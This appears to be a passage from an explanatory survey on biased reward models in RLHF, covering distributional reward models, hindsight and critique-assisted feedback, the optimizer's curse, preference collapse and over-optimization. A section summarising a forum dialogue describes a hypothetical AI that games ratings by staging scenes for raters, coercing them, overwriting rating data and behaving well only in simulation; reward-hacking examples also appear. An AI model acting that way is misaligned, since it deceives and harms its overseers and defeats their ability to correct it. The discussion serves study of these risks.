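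Suppose D beats A in 95% of comparisons, C beats A in 60%, and D beats C in 60%. Giving each response a single score can't match all three results. If each pair is equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts that D beats A 85% of the time and beats C 70% of the time. The distributional model can match the results exactly, with means of 0 for A, 0.82 for C and 1.64 for D, and standard deviations of 0.71 for A and D and 3.17 for C. C's larger spread suggests that some people like it much more than D and others like it much less than A.

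The reference is still the annotators' choices, but the model no longer averages away their disagreement. The developer has to resolve it later, because training a policy usually requires one number per response. Ranking by mean score puts C above A. Ranking by a more cautious figure, such as the score that a response exceeds 95% of the time, puts A first, with −1.2 against −4.4 for C. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that this kind of caution made chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. That is a good reason to be cautious about harmful requests, but it doesn't show that caution is right for questions of taste.

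The spread can be misleading, because people also choose almost at random when they can't judge a response, so C may be confusing rather than divisive. Comparisons from unknown annotators aren't always enough to distinguish these cases. The normal distribution also rules out lopsided disagreement, and a separate distribution for each response doesn't show whether the same people like both C and D.

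### Asking people under better conditions

Developers can also give annotators relevant information before they answer, rather than trying to infer their mistakes afterward. This is the most direct way to aim for reflective preferences.

A person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort the prediction. If a shopping assistant falsely claims that a television has a feature the customer wants, the customer may be happy with the answer, buy the television and only then find that the feature is missing. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation to address this problem. A language model simulates the consequences of following the advice, and the evaluator sees them before giving feedback. In a user study, people achieved their goals more often and were more satisfied with a chatbot trained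 this way than with one trained on immediate feedback.

Hindsight feedback works best when the consequences are clear and appear soon. It is stated to reflect what helps the user, but in effect it corrects toward the evaluator's judgment of the simulated outcome. If the simulation treats the assistant's false claim about the television as true, the simulated customer stays satisfied and the feedback doesn't correct the error. Hindsight can also penalize sound advice that led to a bad result by chance, unless evaluators see a range of possible outcomes. For a question about whether to have a child, a simulation would have to predict how the choice would change the person judging it.

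Critiques help annotators without any prediction of the future. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to point out problems in summaries, and reported in 2022 that people who read these critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, studied critiques of computer code in 2024. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also invented some bugs, but people working with it invented fewer than the model did alone and caught a similar number of real ones.

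How far a critique moves the reward gap depends on how many annotators notice the problem. Suppose that annotators who notice L's error pick L 35% of the time, and that only 20% of annotators notice it unaided. For L to win 60% of comparisons overall, the rest must pick it about 66% of the time. If a critique raises the fraction who notice to 80%, L's win share falls to

0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.6625 = 0.4125,

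and the gap moves from +0.405 to −0.354. That is about three quarters of the way to the reflective gap of −0.619. An invented flaw in S would push the gap back toward L, as would a critic that examined S more severely.

To check whether critiques inform annotators or merely steer them, a developer can plant known errors in some responses and attach false criticisms to others. Good assistance should help annotators find the errors without making them accept the false criticisms. The test is much less useful for tone or politics, where nobody can plant an uncontroversial error. Ferrara and colleagues' method has a similar limit, because the developer has to decide what counts as bias.

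### The methods compared

The table gives the reference that each method implies, which may differ from the one its developers had in mind.

| Method | Implied reference | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a named feature | Equal scores for responses that differ only in that feature | The feature is irrelevant, and the edited signals carry nothing else | Useful content loses value, or the bias reverses |
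| Causal factoring | Annotators' choices, predicted from as little information as possible | Unwanted features add little to the predictions | Biases that annotators really have remain |
| Reweighting toward benchmark results | The benchmark designers' standard | The benchmark covers the intended uses | Performance falls on tasks outside the benchmark |
| Prediction-powered correction | Trusted annotators' choices | The trusted pairs resemble the rest | The annotators' mistakes replace better AI judgments |
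| Doubly robust estimation | The best fit to annotators' choices | Either the sampling policy or the auxiliary model is right | The estimate is precise, but no single score fits people's choices |
| Propensity correction | What logged users liked at the time | The developer can separate liking from the tendency to act | Satisfied users who do nothing count as dissatisfied |
| Demographic weighting | The target population's choices | Annotators are typical of their groups on each kind of question | Differences within groups remain |
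| Distributional reward model | Annotators' choices, with the aggregation rule left open | A wide spread means that people disagree | Confusing responses look divisive |
| Hindsight feedback | Preferences after seeing the consequences | The simulated consequences are realistic | The simulation repeats the answer's false claims |
| Critique-assisted judgment | Preferences after hearing about possible flaws | The critiques are accurate and even-handed | Annotators believe invented flaws |

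## Whether an unbiased reward model would produce unbiased behaviour

Even if everyone agrees on the correct scores and a reward model's scores match them on average, a policy trained on those scores can still go wrong. Training makes high-scoring responses more common, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model happened to overrate it.

### Why the top score is usually too high

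Suppose a reward model scores 100 equally good responses, each with a true score of 0, and adds to each score an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The scores are unbiased because the errors have a mean of zero. But a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring response also keeps the largest of the 100 errors, which is 2.51 on average.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 article on decision analysis. In their example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are truly worth zero, and the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The excess grows slowly with the number of options. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper limit on this excess of √(2 log N) for N responses. For 10,000 responses, the limit is 4.29 and the actual average is 3.85.

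Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and whoever overestimates most tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of such cases. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of three or four bidders made some profit, while groups of six or seven lost money.

The optimizer's curse weakens when the options differ clearly in quality. This pattern still held after Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed an error in their simulation. With two equally good responses and standard normal errors, the higher score is too high by 0.56 on average. If one response is better by 3 standard deviations of the error, the average excess is only 0.06, because the better response nearly always scores higher, whatever its error.

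Overrating the winner does no harm by itself. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing treatments after randomized experiments, points out that regret, the quality lost by not choosing the best option, depends only on which option the experimenter selects and not on its estimated value. If 100 responses are equally good, regret is zero whichever one is selected, although a developer who believed the winning score would be disappointed.

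When responses do differ, picking the top score usually improves quality, but by less than the score indicates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the size of the exaggeration as

(1 − h²) · σ · κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the fraction of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average maximum of N standard normal draws. If true quality and error both have a variance of 1, then σ is 1.41 and h² is 0.5. The winner among 100 responses scores 3.55 above average, but its true quality is only 1.77 above average.

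### How biased scores can lead to better choices

That calculation assumes errors are the same size for every response. A reward model probably makes larger errors on unusual responses, because its training data contain fewer of them.

Suppose that 50 of the 100 responses are ordinary and 50 are unusual. True quality follows a standard normal distribution in both groups, but the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for ordinary responses and 2 for unusual ones. All the scores are unbiased. The top-scoring response is almost always an unusual one. Its score averages about 5.0, but its true quality averages only about 1.0.

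To correct for this, the developer can shrink each score toward the average quality, which is 0 here, by multiplying it by

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of error).

This factor is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 for ordinary responses and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 for unusual ones. The winner is now almost always an ordinary response, with an average true quality of about 2.0, twice what it was before shrinking. But the new scores are biased. A response with a true quality of 2 scores 1.6 on average if it is ordinary and 0.4 if it is unusual.

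The biased scores lead to better choices because a developer choosing by score needs to know the average quality of responses with the same score, and shrinking makes each score equal to that average. An unbiased score is instead right on average among responses of the same true quality. Shrinking also reduces the average squared error, from 4 to 0.8 for unusual responses and from 0.25 to 0.20 for ordinary ones, because the lower variance reduces the error by more than the added bias increases it.

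A lower squared error doesn't guarantee a better choice either. If every response had the same error variance, shrinking would multiply all the scores by the same factor, which would make them more accurate without changing which response scores highest.

Shrinking also depends on a prior, which is an assumption made before seeing the scores about how quality varies. If unusual responses were better on average, pulling their scores toward 0 would hide some of the best ones. Smith and Winkler recommended Bayesian methods for this adjustment. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that they used a hierarchical analysis, which estimates the prior from the whole set of options. *From Curiosity to Caution* favors pessimistic selection, which also introduces a bias on purpose by marking down responses whose scores are uncertain.

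### Preference collapse

A reward model with no errors at all can still produce a policy that misrepresents the population. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the idea that a policy should produce each response as often as people prefer it. If 60% of people would rather hear coffee than tea when they ask for a drink suggestion, the policy should suggest coffee 60% of the time. In general, a preference-matching policy satisfies

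π(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y′.

Standard training with a KL penalty has a different optimum, which multiplies the starting policy by exp(r/β). With two responses and a win share of p for the first, the trained policy's odds of producing it are

starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

These odds match the population's for every p only if the starting policy is evenly split and β is 1. The table shows how often the trained policy suggests coffee when 60% of people prefer it.

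| Starting policy suggests coffee | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

Xiao and colleagues emphasize the influence of the starting policy, which hasn't yet been aligned with people's preferences. If that policy almost always gives one answer, training with β = 1 barely changes that. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, minority preferences virtually disappear. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with another from a broad family of divergences doesn't remove the problem.

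To see whether starting policies are this lopsided in practice, they sampled pairs of responses from two language models. The starting policy's probability for one response relative to the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. They suspect length is partly responsible, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 50-token response is 1,024 times as likely as a 60-token one. However, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model can suggest coffee in thousands of wordings, and the probabilities of two particular texts are a poor guide to how often it suggests coffee rather than tea.

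For a remedy, Xiao and colleagues looked for a term R(π) that would make preference matching the optimum when added to the reward. At the optimum, every response must satisfy

r + R(π) + πR′(π) = constant.

Matching requires r = log π + constant, so R(π) + πR′(π) must equal −log π plus a constant. The left side is the derivative of πR(π), and integrating gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The terms with C₁ and C₂ don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π over the policy's own responses is its entropy, a measure of how varied the responses are. The remedy is therefore to maximize expected reward plus entropy, with no reference to the starting policy.

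Applying the entropy term directly produced gibberish. Almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and a reward model trained on real answers gives them unreliable scores. In the smaller of the two models, perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses from at each step. Xiao and colleagues then restricted the entropy term to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting policy and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

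The restricted version reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 in Llama-2-7B, the larger model, and from 1.16 to 0.68 in OPT-1.3B, the smaller one. A perfect match would score zero, so most of the mismatch remained. The measure compares the policy with the reward model, not with people, so it can't show whether the policy represents anyone well.

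Later work places more emphasis on β. According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), developers typically set it between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the population's preferences to a power between 10 and 100. If the model starts out evenly split between two views, a 51-to-49 division of opinion becomes 60 to 40 with β = 0.1 and 98 to 2 with β = 0.01. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. Its remedy divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing that outcome, so that rare outcomes count for more. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a small β is especially risky when the model can't represent the ideal policy, because training may then settle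 on a narrow set of high-reward answers, even if they are far from the policy's starting point.

Others see the KL penalty as protection against collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting policy gives every option some probability, so does the optimal policy. That rules out complete collapse, but a policy that suggests tea once in 520 answers still gives tea some probability. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity declined continuously without a penalty. The penalty preserved some diversity when the starting model was already capable, but it lowered training accuracy.

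Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, also want policies to reflect the population's preferences in proportion to how many people hold them. They use pairwise comparisons to work out which distributions of preferences are possible, then build a policy from those estimates. A developer can move the policy gradually toward the Condorcet winner, the response that beats every other response in pairwise comparisons.

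Proportionality isn't always the right goal. If 60% of people want coffee and 40% want tea, always suggesting coffee gives 60% of people the suggestion they prefer. A matching policy, which suggests coffee 60% of the time and tea 40% of the time, serves both groups but gives people their preference only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for questions of opinion or taste. If a policy matched the annotators' choices between L, the long agreeable answer with a factual error, and S, the short correction, it would repeat the error 60% of the time. We therefore need a reference for behavior, as well as one for scores, to call the policy's behavior biased.

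### Whether a slightly wrong score could be catastrophic

Real reward models also have systematic errors, and people disagree about how much harm these would do in a powerful AI system. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a forum dialogue from November 2023, Eli Tyre and John Wentworth discuss Yudkowsky's claim that perfectly maximizing human ratings would kill the people who give them.

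Tyre accepts that a reward model trained on ratings will be wrong in places, and expects some loss of value there. But Tyre doesn't see why a score that is slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. Wentworth answers that "bias" misleadingly suggests a small error. An approximate score is fine if it is approximately right everywhere, but in many situations ratings are "predictably spectacularly far off" from what people want.

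An invented example shows why "everywhere" matters. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the score is exactly right for all but one response in 1,000, which has a true quality of −5 but scores 10. The average error over all responses is only 0.015. A developer samples some number of responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Responses sampled | Average winning score | Winner's average true quality |
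|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 3.22 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 7.51 | −1.97 |
| 10,000 | 10.00 | −5.00 |

With ten samples, the flaw barely lowers average quality, which would be 1.54 with perfect scores. With 10,000, the developer almost certainly gets one of the flawed responses. Subtracting the average bias of 0.015 from every score would not change how the responses rank.

Tyre replies that small inaccuracies can matter in ordinary situations too. At age 20, Tyre tried to read as many pages per day as possible and ended up reading easier books. Wentworth agrees that ratings are a poor guide even in everyday life. Theme park visitors, for instance, may spend 95% of their time in line, but lines make up much less of what they remember.

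Wentworth's more alarming argument is that training would favour a system that aims for high ratings, because it earns more reward wherever high ratings and good outcomes differ. Outside training, with more power, such a system might stage the scenes that raters see, force them to press the approval button or overwrite the database of ratings. Tyre objects that developers would penalize such acts in simulations. Wentworth answers that a system with an accurate model of its training would know that simulated raters don't produce the real ratings, so it could behave well in the simulation and still attack the real raters later.

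Tyre remains only partly convinced, because a system might learn simple aversions, such as an aversion to hurting people, before it understood the rating process, and these might persist. Wentworth expects highly general systems to rely mostly on explicit models and search rather than on such habits. Tyre points out that GPT-4, then a leading model, was fairly general but seemed closer to a collection of overlapping habits. Wentworth also notes that Yudkowsky's claim covers only what would happen if a system optimized hard for ratings, and doesn't establish that training produces such systems.

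One commenter on the dialogue, citing proofs written with Drake Thomas, treated a score as true value plus an independent error. If extremely high values are more common than extremely large errors, selecting harder for the score increases true value without limit. The same holds when extremes of both are rare enough, as with normal distributions. Another commenter doubted that errors are independent of value, and the first agreed that independence was the weakest assumption. In the table above, error and value are closely linked, because only very bad responses have large errors.

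### What over-optimization looks like in practice

Over-optimization means pursuing a score so hard that the quality it was meant to measure falls. In a 2017 experiment, people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The system learned to hold the hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write summaries, using KL penalties of different strengths. As the penalty weakened, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. Some of the over-optimized summaries contained triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

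*Decision System Engineering* describes the same pattern when developers sample many responses and keep the one the reward model scores highest. As the number of samples grows, the reward model's score keeps rising, but the "gold" reward from a trusted scorer peaks and then declines.

Testing a reward model on ordinary data may not reveal errors in its predictions for the options it ranks highest. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate and calibrated on randomized data, yet the treatment it ranks highest achieves nothing. The model fits a straight line, so it always recommends the most extreme treatment, where its prediction is badly wrong. Holding out separate data for the final check doesn't prevent this error.

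Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reports that most RLHF systems still used a KL penalty in 2026, and that one purpose of such constraints is to prevent over-optimization. However, the policy can still produce harmful responses that were already fairly likely at the start.

Experiments like the one on summaries also can't settle the dispute between Tyre and Wentworth, because they rely on people's judgments to detect a decline, and those people may share the annotators' mistakes.

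### The case that training tolerates biased ratings

Zack M. Davis presents the opposing case in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a fictional dialogue between the optimistic Simplicia and the pessimistic Doomimir. Simplicia cites an experiment in which neural networks learned to recognize handwritten digits well even with 20 noisy labels for every correct one, provided that the correct label was slightly more common than any single wrong one. She argues by analogy that biased ratings should make an AI system slightly worse, not deadly.

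Simplicia also argues that failures of this kind can be easy to fix. An AI system trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level learned to run right even when the coin was elsewhere. Moving the coin in a few percent of training episodes was enough to correct this. Doomimir asks whether anyone could have predicted that failure, which would be necessary with a system too powerful to test safely. Simplicia concedes that the philosophical argument is plausible, but thinks the outcome depends on facts about how networks learn.

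The digit experiment is less reassuring about systematic errors. If the 20 noisy labels are spread evenly over ten digits, the correct digit gets 3 of every 21 labels and each wrong digit gets 2, so the most common label is still correct. In a related test, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50% when one wrong label was as common as the right one. With L and S, 60% of annotators pick the answer containing the mistake, so the most common label is not the one they would choose on reflection.

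Experiments that OpenAI published in 2023 address the question more directly by training strong language models on labels from weaker ones and comparing the results with correct answers. The strong models often repeated the weak models' mistakes, though they would have made some of them anyway. Stronger models repeated the mistakes less often, which supports Simplicia's view. But when a weak model's errors were easy to predict, the strong model copied many of them. A preference for long, agreeable answers is probably just as easy to predict.
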